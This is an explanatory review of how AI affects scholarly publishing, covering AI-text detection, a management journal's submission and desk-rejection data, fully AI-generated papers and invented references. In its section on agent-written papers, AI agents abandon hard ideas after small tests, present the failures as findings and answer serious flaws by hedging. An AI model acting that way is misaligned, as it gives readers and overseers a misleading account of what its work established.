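The detector was also applied only to abstracts, which are short and which authors may polish more heavily than the rest of a paper. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore checked introductions on arXiv and bioRxiv. Papers with more AI text in the abstract tended to have more in the introduction too, though the correlation was moderate (0.59 and 0.45), and introductions generally contained less. When they used introductions instead of abstracts to determine when bioRxiv authors adopted AI, the gain in output was slightly smaller.

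Publication is also a rough measure of quality for more mundane reasons. Good papers can spend years in review, and some authors never submit their preprints to a journal. Publication records are also incomplete. When the researchers searched by hand for 50 SSRN papers that seemed unpublished, they found that five had been published.

### Quality in more recent papers

The papers in the *Science* study date from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its results on complexity may not hold for the models authors use now. *MELD* (2026), which presents a new AI detector, divides each year's ICLR submissions into ten equal groups by how likely their abstracts are to be AI text. Acceptance rates were about the same in every group except the one most likely to be AI text, where they were lower. This suggests that ordinary AI assistance does a paper little harm or good, but that papers with the most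 obvious AI text are weaker or less well liked.

Filimonovic and colleagues ranked journals by their prestige in 2019 and found that in 2025, AI-assisted writers published in journals that were on average about 1% more prestigious than expected. Each author's best placement of the year improved by 5%, and their worst fell by 3%. Authors who publish more papers will tend, by chance, to have more extreme best and worst placements. With the number of papers held constant, the improvement in the best placement shrank to 2.8%, and the decline in the worst was no longer statistically significant.

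Publications in the top 5% of journals rose by 81%, slightly more than those elsewhere, so the additional articles did not go only to weak journals. But the study covers only accepted articles, so it does not show how many manuscripts editors rejected. A journal's prestige is also only loosely related to the quality of any one article in it.

### Incentives when polish is cheap

By making polishing faster, LLMs could also draw authors' time away from research. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which authors divide their effort between the research and its presentation. Suppose an extra hour on the research raises a paper's chance of acceptance by one percentage point, while an extra hour on the writing raises it by half a point. The author does better to work on the research. If an LLM lets the author do four hours' worth of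 polishing in one, an hour of polishing raises the chance by two points and becomes the better choice.

The reviewers in this example reward good writing exactly as they did before, when doing so did no harm. Bichler and Gopal show that the more easily authors can improve their presentation, the less weight reviewers can safely give it, provided that research and presentation still compete for the author's time. They recommend that review forms cover a paper's contribution separately from its writing. The argument is weaker if a model can improve the prose until more polishing gains nothing, because authors could then go back to the research.

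Readers find it hard to ignore presentation. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists gave higher ratings to working papers that had been edited for language. Some of that preference may be reasonable, since clear writing makes a contribution easier to assess.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on the prose may turn to the author's name and university. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly began to favour work histories. Such a change by editors would hurt young researchers and those at little-known universities abroad, who have the shortest records and, in most of these studies, gained the most from help with their writing.

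## How editors and referees judge papers written largely by AI

Studies of preprints can only infer how editors judge AI-assisted work, because preprint servers don't record which manuscripts journal editors rejected. *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, keeps records of its rejections. Four of its editors, Claudine Gartenberg, Sharique Hasan, Alex Murray and Lamar Pierce, analyzed the journal's records as its AI task force and published the results in April 2026 as *More Versus Better*. It covers 6,957 first submissions by 11,887 authors and 10,389 reviews by 2,519 reviewers, from January 2021 to February 2026. Nearly two years of that period came before ChatGPT, which gave the editors a baseline for their AI-text detector.

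### How the journal measured AI writing

The task force ran the detector Pangram on every abstract and on the 79% of reviews that reviewers had entered as text rather than uploaded as PDFs. It took a score below 15% to mean little or no AI use, 15% to 30% to mean that a person wrote the text with some AI help, 30% to 70% to mean that a model had substantial control over the text, and above 70% to mean that a model wrote most of it. Because abstracts are short, their scores mix the detector's confidence with its estimate of how much of the text is AI-generated, so a score of 40% does not mean that a model wrote 40% of the words. The task force's own article, for which it used Claude to outline one section and smooth awkward phrasing, scored 8.8%.

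On average, abstracts were a fair guide to whole papers. In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, those whose abstracts scored above 70% had high scores in every section, including methods and results. Individual papers varied a good deal, and some with low-scoring abstracts had high-scoring bodies. When Nakajima and Mizuno had LLMs rewrite social science abstracts, Pangram classified 26.5% of them as human-written, so the lowest band surely contains some AI-assisted papers.

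The appendix to *More Versus Better* also has some evidence on whether detectors are still biased against non-native writers. Among 2,022 submissions from before ChatGPT, Pangram gave teams working entirely outside English-speaking countries no higher scores than other teams, so it does not seem to have misclassified their English as AI-generated.

### A 42% rise in submissions

The best-known result is that submissions rose by 42%. Some reports have misreported this as a 42% rise in AI use, including Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026) in its opening sentence, although it quoted the correct statement further down. AI use grew far more. Nearly all abstracts scored below 15% before ChatGPT, and by February 2026 most scored above that.

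The 42% rise in submissions compares January 2022 to November 2023 with January 2024 to November 2025. The task force calls the first period "before ChatGPT", but 12 of its 23 months came after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. If LLMs were already increasing submissions in 2023, a comparison with a period entirely before ChatGPT would show a larger rise. By the task force's count, the pandemic had raised submissions by 20%.

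The number of manuscripts scoring below 15% fell while every other band grew, and the task force concludes that AI drove the increase in submissions. But the same pattern could also have appeared if AI had not caused the increase. If submissions had risen 42% for an unrelated reason while half of all authors started using an LLM, the number of human-written manuscripts would still have fallen, and all the growth would have been in the AI bands. Submissions were also already rising before ChatGPT.

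### Universities that reward publication counts

The Organization Science AI Task Force found stronger evidence by comparing universities. Many business schools promote staff partly by counting their papers in a fixed list of journals, and some pay bonuses for them. The task force's *More Versus Better, Part III* traces this to the people who make the decisions. A provost cannot tell whether an accounting paper is good, and even a management scholar may struggle to, but both can count papers. Counting worked tolerably when a paper in a top journal took years to produce.

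One influential list comes from the University of Texas at Dallas, which has ranked business schools since 2005 by their output in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Schools do not publish their incentives, so the task force inferred them from changes in each school's yearly output in these journals. It classified a school as responsive to the list if its increase from the years before 2005 to 2005–2020 was above the median. It then paired 48 of these schools with 48 others that had published about as much before 2005.

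After ChatGPT's release, the responsive schools increased their submissions to *Organization Science* by about 1.2 manuscripts per school per year more than their counterparts did. Nearly all of the difference came from manuscripts with AI scores above 15%. This supports the idea that LLMs add the most papers where universities reward quantity.

It less strongly supports the task force's broader claim that incentives explain heavy reliance on AI. About 60% of the extra manuscripts scored between 15% and 30%, and the journal's editors treated papers in that band as well as they treated human-written ones. The increase in the top band was tiny and lost statistical significance when the task force excluded schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. A school may also have published more after 2005 because it hired more researchers. The task force itself calls the measure noisy.

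Pierce, the journal's editor-in-chief, said in an interview for WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* that it was hard to blame junior scholars for producing more papers if universities reward it. He wants universities to judge people on their best few contributions. This takes longer than counting papers and is more subjective, and many public universities adopted paper counts partly to protect candidates from biased assessments.

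Journals could also charge a fee that rises with the number of papers an author has under review at once, or set a yearly cap. The task force suggests both options but doesn't recommend either outright. A fee would fall mainly on the authors who use the most reviewing time, but it would need exemptions for authors with little money.

### Harder abstracts

The average abstract's Flesch Reading Ease was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021, but this compares only two months, the second at the end of a steep fall. Over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, with the four bands weighted by size, the average score was about 0.25 standard deviations below the average for 2013 to early 2026. Scores had barely changed between 2013 and late 2022. After that, the abstracts with the most AI text were the hardest to read.

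A change in who submits can explain at most part of this, because the task force also found a difference between abstracts by the same author. Those with an AI score of 100% were about one standard deviation harder to read than those with a score of zero.

The task force's measures of writing quality are mixed, although it concludes that AI has made the writing worse. AI-heavy abstracts contained more jargon and more nouns made from verbs, such as "operationalization". They also had fewer passive sentences and more specific details, such as numbers, both of which most writing guides recommend. They contained less hedging too, which the task force acknowledges a reader could take for overconfidence.

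### What the editors decided

At *Organization Science*, a managing editor first checks each manuscript for plagiarism and other basic problems. A manuscript that passes goes to a deputy editor, who may reject it or send it to a senior editor closer to the subject, who may also reject it without review. The task force does not report final acceptances by band, so the table stops at the earlier stage, an invitation to revise and resubmit. The last column leaves out reviewed papers that had received neither a rejection nor an invitation.

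| AI score of abstract | Manuscripts since ChatGPT | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Invited to revise, among reviewed papers with a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 23% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 24% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 15% |

Light AI use did not visibly hurt a paper's chances. Papers in the 15–30% band received slightly more invitations than those in the lowest band, though the difference could be due to chance. Papers above 30% fared much worse. The task force writes that desk rejection was nearly 30 percentage points more common above 30% than below it, but its own counts give rates of 62% and 43%, a gap of 19 points. Only the top band shows a gap close to 30 points.

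The 3.2% figure probably slightly understates how well heavily AI-written papers do. Of the 144 sent to reviewers, 46 had no decision in the table, presumably because many had arrived recently. Among those with a decision, 15% were invited to revise, against 23% in the lowest band. Heavily AI-written papers therefore did worse with reviewers too, but editors rejected most of them without review.

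With readability and submission date held constant, manuscripts with an AI score of 100% were about 27 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than those with a score of zero. A difference of one standard deviation in readability changed the rate by less than three points, so long words were not the main reason. Editors were evidently responding to something else in these papers, perhaps a thin argument or a poor choice of data. The task force thinks it unlikely that editors recognised the text as AI-generated. This is an assumption, and there is reason to doubt it, because machine-learning reviewers told Lepp and Smith that they looked for ChatGPT's phrasing.

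### Authors abroad and newcomers

Where authors worked explained some of the 27-point gap, which fell to 19 points when the task force controlled for whether all of a team's members worked at institutions outside English-speaking countries. Such teams had a desk-rejection rate 32 points higher than other teams with similar AI scores and readability, and using AI did not narrow the difference. This difference may be due as much to topics, theories or methods that suit the journal less well as to language.

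Among papers that went to reviewers, the disadvantage for these teams shrank to about eight points. Heavy AI use did not seem to disadvantage them further at this stage, but it was associated with an 11-point higher rejection rate for teams with at least one author at an English-speaking institution. The task force thinks reviewers did not mark the teams abroad down twice, but does not think AI helped those teams.

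The task force also writes that newcomers gain nothing in review from using AI, but no table in *More Versus Better* compares outcomes between first-time authors who used AI and those who did not. The tables show only that teams with more previous submissions to the journal used AI very slightly less.

### Weak papers or weak authors

The task force considers two ways heavy AI use might be linked to weak papers. Some authors may weaken their papers by accepting whatever the model writes without thinking it through. Others may rely on AI because they have not worked on a paper enough and hope that polished prose will rescue it.

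The most useful evidence is in the appendix to *More Versus Better*, which looks at 2,447 manuscripts by first authors who had submitted at least twice. Across all of them, an AI score of 100% was associated with a desk-rejection rate 25 percentage points higher than a score of zero. Between manuscripts by the same author, the difference was 5.5 points and could have been due to chance. Authors who rely heavily on AI therefore seem to have more of their papers desk-rejected even when they use it less.

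This result counts somewhat against both of the task force's explanations. If unthinking use of a model made good papers worse, or if authors used it mainly for their weakest work, an author's AI-heavy papers should do clearly worse than their other papers. But the margin of error is wide, running from a six-point advantage for AI-heavy papers to a 17-point disadvantage, and few authors submit to this journal often enough to allow a precise estimate. Editors may also have been influenced by who the author was.

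If a high AI score is mostly a sign that an author's work tends to be weaker, it may help editors decide which papers to read first, but it is a poor reason to reject a paper unread. The task force recommends using detectors only to flag papers, because automatic rejection would be premature and would encourage authors to game the score.

The organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track rejected papers because of their Pangram results, but took precautions, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). They had Pangram score passages of about 100 words, targeted papers in which it flagged at least half of the passages, and considered authors' declarations and patterns of submission. A paper that an LLM had merely polished would be unlikely to reach that threshold if the detector's errors in different passages were independent.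 But they may not be independent, since a writing style that causes an error in one passage may well cause another in the next.

### AI-written reviews at the same journal

Over 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* also scored above 15% for AI text. The task force compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with more AI text were much harder to read, but no longer or shorter. The difference in readability between a score of zero and 100% was about 2.4 standard deviations. Reviews with more AI text also used more words connected with theory, such as "mechanism" and "framework", and fewer connected with data, such as "sample" and "survey". Both shifts were about a quarter of a standard deviation.

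Counting words shows which topics a reviewer discussed, but not whether the criticism was right. A review that focuses on theory may still be the best one the author receives. The task force is concerned that AI-written reviews cover a narrower range of topics, so authors hear less about problems with their data.

AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper. The task force suspects that editors discount them and rely on other reviewers or their own reading. Editors also have more manuscripts to screen. The journal has increased its deputy editors from six to 11 and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, and some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

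### A defence of AI in research

Jana Thiel, a management scholar at EDHEC Business School in France, replied in May with *In defense of more and better AI in the production and review* (Thiel, 2026). Thiel shares the task force's worry about the volume of weak papers but disputes what the data show about AI. Thiel regards Flesch Reading Ease as a measure of Anglo-American taste. A researcher trained in German philosophy may write long, dense sentences that score badly but contain a good argument. An author can also work out all the ideas and have a model write the prose, so a score above 30% does not show that the author has given up control of the thinking.

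The objection to the Flesch score is largely sound, although Thiel also says the formula rewards linear arguments and the active voice, which it does not measure. But the objection does not affect the task force's main finding that editors rejected AI-heavy papers more often even when readability was the same.

The within-author comparison makes it more likely that rejection depends entirely on who uses AI. Thiel also cites it as proof of this, but its margin of error is too wide to rule out a moderate harmful effect of AI itself.

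Thiel's proposals are more ambitious than the task force's. A journal would train an AI "co-editor" on its published articles and its editors' priorities. Authors could discuss a manuscript with it before submitting, and reviewers could consult it about the literature. Ideally, it would recognise a new contribution in prose unfamiliar to the journal's readers. Thiel points out that AI-written reviews have not distorted decisions so far, and expects a system designed for the purpose to do better than tired volunteer reviewers.

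The task force suspects that editors ignore AI-written reviews. If so, the reviews would have no effect on decisions, whatever their quality. A model trained on a journal's past articles might also learn the preferences that Thiel wants it to avoid. Thiel acknowledges that unclear writing sometimes reflects unclear thinking, and that a co-editor would have to distinguish complex ideas in unfamiliar prose from vague ideas in fluent prose.

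### Papers produced entirely by AI

A person was presumably responsible for even the manuscripts with the highest scores at *Organization Science*. AI systems can now produce papers from the first idea to the final draft. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The system proposes ideas in machine learning, discards any that look too much like existing papers, writes and runs the code for experiments, and writes up the results.

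With the organisers' consent, the researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would probably have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do whatever the outcome.

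The workshop was easier to get into than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. It also sought negative results, which the successful paper reported. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not alter the papers. The researchers reviewed all three papers themselves and judged that none was good enough for the main conference.

Intology reported that the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading language-technology conference, had accepted a paper by its AI system, Zochi. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer its reviewers, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

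Kirgis and colleagues doubt that such acceptances reveal much. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many AI-generated papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

Yanan Sui, ICLR's senior workshop chair for 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference bars purely AI-written papers, though organisers usually have no reliable way to detect them. A workshop at NeurIPS (2026) instead opened a track for papers led by AI, along with a public trial of AI reviewing.

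### Two AI papers graded by experts on the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a stricter test than a few hours' review by an overworked referee. They gave an AI agent the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so that it could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that new data no longer resemble its training data. Researchers who had spent months on each question then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

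The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each paper, it had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. It did the engineering with almost no help. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers found no sign that it had faked or hidden results.

Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them when the tests failed, and presented the failures as findings. One grader objected that a few unsuccessful attempts did not prove that every method would fail. Both papers also ran over the page limit, which would have led to desk rejection at NeurIPS.

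The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same problems as the human graders. But the agents treated serious and minor flaws much alike, and mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A human grader called one of the papers "dense and heavily hedged". Liao and colleagues saw the same pattern on a smaller scale when they asked models to make single paragraphs withstand review.

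Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the problems with the page limit and the tiny datasets are not matters of taste. Kirgis and colleagues also gave one of the questions to a second system, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it failed in much the same ways. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

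In a more recent experiment, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents wrote five papers without any research input from people, even on which questions to study. AI reviewers rated the papers as acceptable or borderline for a workshop and below the standard of a main conference, with low marks for novelty. Nobody checked those ratings against human decisions, and AI reviewers can rate papers too highly. The one that Lu and colleagues built would have accepted about half of the 2025 papers that ICLR rejected.

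### Proofs and other results that can be checked

AI systems do much better when software can score their work. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks in which agents have outperformed human experts, including speeding up the training of a small language model. They also cite AlphaEvolve, a system in which LLMs propose programs and automatic tests select the best. It has produced improvements in mathematics and computing.

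A paper can be largely the work of an AI and still be right, and the clearest examples are in mathematics. AI models have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and proof-checking software has verified some of these proofs. The software accepts a proof only if every step follows from the assumptions and earlier steps, so a proof that passes is valid even if the accompanying paper is badly written and no person contributed an idea.

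Referees still have to decide whether the theorem matters and whether the version given to the software is the one people wanted proved, but they no longer need to wonder whether fluent prose hides a mistake in the argument. An editor at *Organization Science* has no comparable check. Someone has to judge whether a survey of managers fits the question and whether the conclusions follow from it, and Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents lacked this kind of judgment.

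## Invented references and nonsense text

References are among the easiest parts of a paper to check, because each one names a work that either exists or doesn't. Since 2023, a growing number of papers have cited works that don't exist, and language models are the most likely reason for most of the increase. Other nonsense in the literature, such as meaningless technical terms and absurd figures, has more varied causes, some of which predate ChatGPT.

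### How a model invents a reference

An LLM writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. It has learned from the references in its training data which surnames and journals appear in a field and what the titles sound like. For a famous paper, the most likely words usually reproduce the real reference. For an obscure paper, or a claim that no paper supports, the model can still produce a plausible author, title, journal and year without looking anything up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references models supplied in experiments from 2023 to 2025 were false. A model connected to a search engine can look up references, but it may not do so for every entry.

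Authors can end up with invented references without asking for any new ones. In July 2026 *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. Its authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in the PubMed index, and asked it to turn them into formatted references. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that most of the dozen or so references in the published version could not be found in public databases. A PubMed ID doesn't contain a paper's title or authors, so a model can't reliably produce them without looking up the ID.

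Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, nearly made a similar mistake. Topaz used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked all the references, but a journal editor found one that the chatbot had added, according to an interview with 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* separates references to works that don't exist from references to real works with wrong details, such as a false author or year. Many cases are somewhere in between. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes a reference to "ContrastiveMix", supposedly a long conference paper by Lin, Chen and Liu about understanding spoken language. That conference did include a paper called ContrastiveMix, but it was a short one by Do, Lee and Hwang about searching across languages. A reader who recognised the name might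 well have accepted the reference.

Some errors in references are not caused by LLMs. İlter also found a *Nature* article credited to "Jo, A.", who did not write it. The name resembles that of the article's illustrator, Paweł Jońca, so a reference manager probably picked up a faulty database record.

### How checkers work and where they err

A reference checker extracts each entry from the paper's reference list and splits it into parts such as title, authors and year. It then searches databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar for a similar title, and may compare the authors too. If the entry includes a DOI, a permanent code for a publication, the checker can also test whether the code leads to the cited work. It flags any entry it cannot match.

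Many flagged references are real. Databases miss some theses, technical reports and works in other languages, and a search can miss a work if an author has translated its title into English. Extracting text from a PDF can also join a DOI to the next word, which makes a valid DOI look invalid.

The first version of İlter's paper, in January 2026, reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. In November, İlter withdrew the figure and rechecked the same papers using their source files instead of text from PDFs. Only 13 of 9,012 references, or 0.14%, were fabricated. None of the 939 citations flagged in the first version was among the 13, and the software used for that version had extracted no citations from 16 of the papers.

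Checkers also miss invented references that borrow from real works, as nine of İlter's 13 did. Two of those nine carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so looking up the number would have seemed to confirm them.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or had other serious faults. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones.

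False alarms matter more when inventions are rare. If four references in 1,000 are invented, software that catches all four and wrongly flags 2% of the others will produce about 20 false alarms. A person therefore has to check the references that the software flags. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as invented, in 14 papers.

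### Counts from computer science conferences

The best-known counts come from GPTZero, which sells a reference checker as well as its AI detector. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. They published 100 references that a person had confirmed as invented. They give the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53, about 1% in either case. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analyzed 100 invented references from 53 NeurIPS papers, apparently the same ones GPTZero had listed. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that 66% of these were complete fabrications.

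Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), who developed RefChecker, independently estimated in *Phantom References* that about one in 20 NeurIPS papers from 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented, including real titles with largely wrong authors. GPTZero said it had found hundreds of cases but published only 100, so its 1% is probably too low. The one in 20 may be too high, because RefChecker flagged many sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test. However, Russinovich and colleagues searched the web again for suspicious entries, which should have removed many of the false alarms.

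GPTZero's figure for ICLR 2026 is much higher. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues checked 300 papers under review and found at least one invented reference in 50 of them. At that rate, more than 3,000 of the conference's 19,525 submissions would have invented references. ICLR's retrospective confirms that many did, but the conference rejected only 779 submissions for violations of any kind without deciding on their merits. Authors withdrew another 5,042, which may have included more cases, but the 300 papers were probably still not typical.

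Invented references have risen sharply at conferences on language technology. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three of them, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one invented reference, and half of those came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. Nature's *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?* (2026) describes what seems to be the same study and puts the share of affected papers at 0.3% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

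The organisers of ACL 2026 later found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. According to ACL, senior organisers themselves checked every citation that software had flagged. The count was lower at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference, where the chairs rejected 21 of 1,181 first-round submissions (1.8%) for citing works that don't exist.

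### Counts from preprints and medical journals

In the largest audit of medical papers, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz and colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million open-access papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz put the accuracy of the system that flagged the references at 91%. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers could not determine how the fabricated references came about, and they tested how many flagged references were truly false but not how many false ones the system had missed.

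Zhao and colleagues covered more fields, checking 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They measured the share of references whose titles they could not find in three databases, and counted any increase since the arrival of ChatGPT as invented references, without trying to decide which individual ones were invented. This method excludes ordinary errors as long as they stayed equally common. If researchers have started citing more very recent or obscure works that the databases miss, the estimate will be too high.

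By August 2025, invented references made up an estimated 0.39% of all references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, the social science server. Zhao and colleagues projected 146,932 invented references across the four collections for all of 2025. About two-thirds of the monthly total came from PubMed Central, where they checked a 10% sample.

The two estimates for medical papers differ widely. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% implies about 14 invented references for every 100 papers. The *Lancet* audit found about one for every 200 papers in late 2025. Part of the gap arises because the audit checked only references with an identifier, which an invented work may not have, so its figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure is less certain because nobody confirmed the references one by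 one.

| Source | What was checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 1% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | About 5% of papers, with two or more likely cases |
| Esau and colleagues | 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 | 17% of papers |
| Nature | Three computer science conferences, 2025 | 2.6% of papers |
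| *Lancet* audit, from Retraction Watch | Biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.36% of papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv preprints, August 2025 | 0.39% of references |
| Zhao and colleagues | Papers in PubMed Central, August 2025 | 0.27% of references |
| İlter | 50 arXiv surveys about LLMs, late 2025 and early 2026 | 0.14% of references |

The percentage of papers with a false reference is not comparable to the percentage of references that are false, since a paper with 50 references has 50 chances to contain a false one. But the counts that cover several years all rise steeply. Zhao and colleagues and the *Lancet* audit both place the start of the sharpest increase in mid-2024. Models have since become better at looking works up, and Retraction Watch suggested in the headline of its *Weekend reads* (2026) for November 28 that invented references "may be a thing of the past". That could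 prove true of new manuscripts, but the *Lancet* audit still found an increase among papers published in early 2026.

### What an invented reference shows about a paper

At a minimum, an invented reference shows that nobody on the team checked it before submission. In a survey of 97 researchers, 41.5% said they copied and pasted formatted references without checking them, according to Tay, a data librarian at Singapore Management University.

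An invented reference does not show that a paper's experiments are wrong or that a model wrote the paper, as NeurIPS told Fortune (2026) when asked about GPTZero's findings. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. One group of authors on GPTZero's list named the real paper they had meant to cite.

ACL's organisers take a stricter view, arguing that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document. The computer scientist Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, suggests that many citations are included mainly to show that the author knows the literature. If a citation like that were fabricated, removing it would not change the paper's conclusions, but the authors would still have claimed to know a literature they had not read.

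There is some evidence that papers with invented references are weaker on average. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. The moderators were not checking reference lists systematically, so they mostly rejected manuscripts for other reasons. Papers with more signs of LLM writing also had more invented references. But invented references are a poor guide to the quality of a single paper. Two of the 50 ICLR submissions on GPTZero's list had average review scores of 8 out of 10, although most of the others scored below 5.

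The number of false references and their role in the argument are better guides to a paper's reliability than the presence of one. Most affected papers in Zhao and colleagues' data had only a few. But one cancer paper in the *Lancet* audit had 18 fabricated references among the 30 the team could check, and it is hard to see how such a paper could have a sound basis. False references do more damage in review articles, because a review's evidence consists of the works it cites and doctors rely on reviews when they write treatment guidelines. Topaz's team found false references about 57% more often in reviews than in other papers.

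Invented references also distort who gets credit. When Zhao and colleagues could match the names on invented references to real people, those people had published 68.8% more papers than the people credited in comparable genuine references. The scholars may never find out. Sarah S. Richardson learned that an invented citation involved her work only because the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed her, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

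### Nonsense that began before chatbots

In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill report that Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse and an expert on fake papers, found a reference to himself that he didn't recognise in a dental journal. In 2021, Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov described what they called "tortured phrases", strange substitutes for standard scientific terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, "colossal information" for big data and "profound neural organization" for a deep neural network.

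Paraphrasing software was probably the source. It replaces words with synonyms so that copied text will get past a plagiarism checker, and it often replaces the words in fixed terms such as "big data" too. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and it would rarely make this mistake, because the standard terms are so common in an LLM's training data. LLMs have made such copying harder to spot, since they can reword a passage and leave its terminology intact.

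A specialist who read carefully would have questioned the phrase "counterfeit consciousness". Many of the first cases appeared in special issues of the Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, and the publisher later said its normal review process had been compromised. It is doubtful that an independent expert read those papers at all.

Scanning electron microscopy is a common laboratory technique, but "vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist. The phrase can be traced to a 1959 article about bacteria that was printed in two columns. When someone digitised it, the software read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other. A second source was probably translation from Persian, in which the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. The phrase appeared in papers by Iranian researchers in 2017 and 2019,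 before LLMs were in general use.

Language models then picked up the mistake. In 2025 Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology asked several models to complete passages from the original papers. GPT-3 regularly supplied "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers thought it most likely came from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages used in training. They found the term in 22 papers on Google Scholar. For any one recent paper, though, it is hard to tell whether the author mistranslated a word, copied the phrase from an earlier paper or got it from a model.

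Reviewers may have accepted the term "vegetative electron microscopy" because it looks like a technique they hadn't heard of. Elsevier at first defended its use in one paper as a way of referring to electron microscopy of vegetative structures, but later issued a correction.

### Chatbot phrases and the Frontiers rat

Leftover chatbot phrases, by contrast, are LLM output that authors have pasted into their papers. In August 2023 *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, published a paper containing the words "Regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT. Cabanac noticed them, and the publisher retracted the paper because the authors had not declared that they used ChatGPT. In 2024 an Elsevier journal published an article on batteries whose introduction began, "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Another Elsevier journal published a medical case report that included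 a chatbot's apology for having no access to patient data because it was an AI language model.

Reference lists contain similar leftovers, including placeholders that a model or an author left and nobody filled in. One NeurIPS paper that GPTZero listed gave the author of two references as "Firstname Lastname", and another paper cited preprints with numbers ending in "XXXX".

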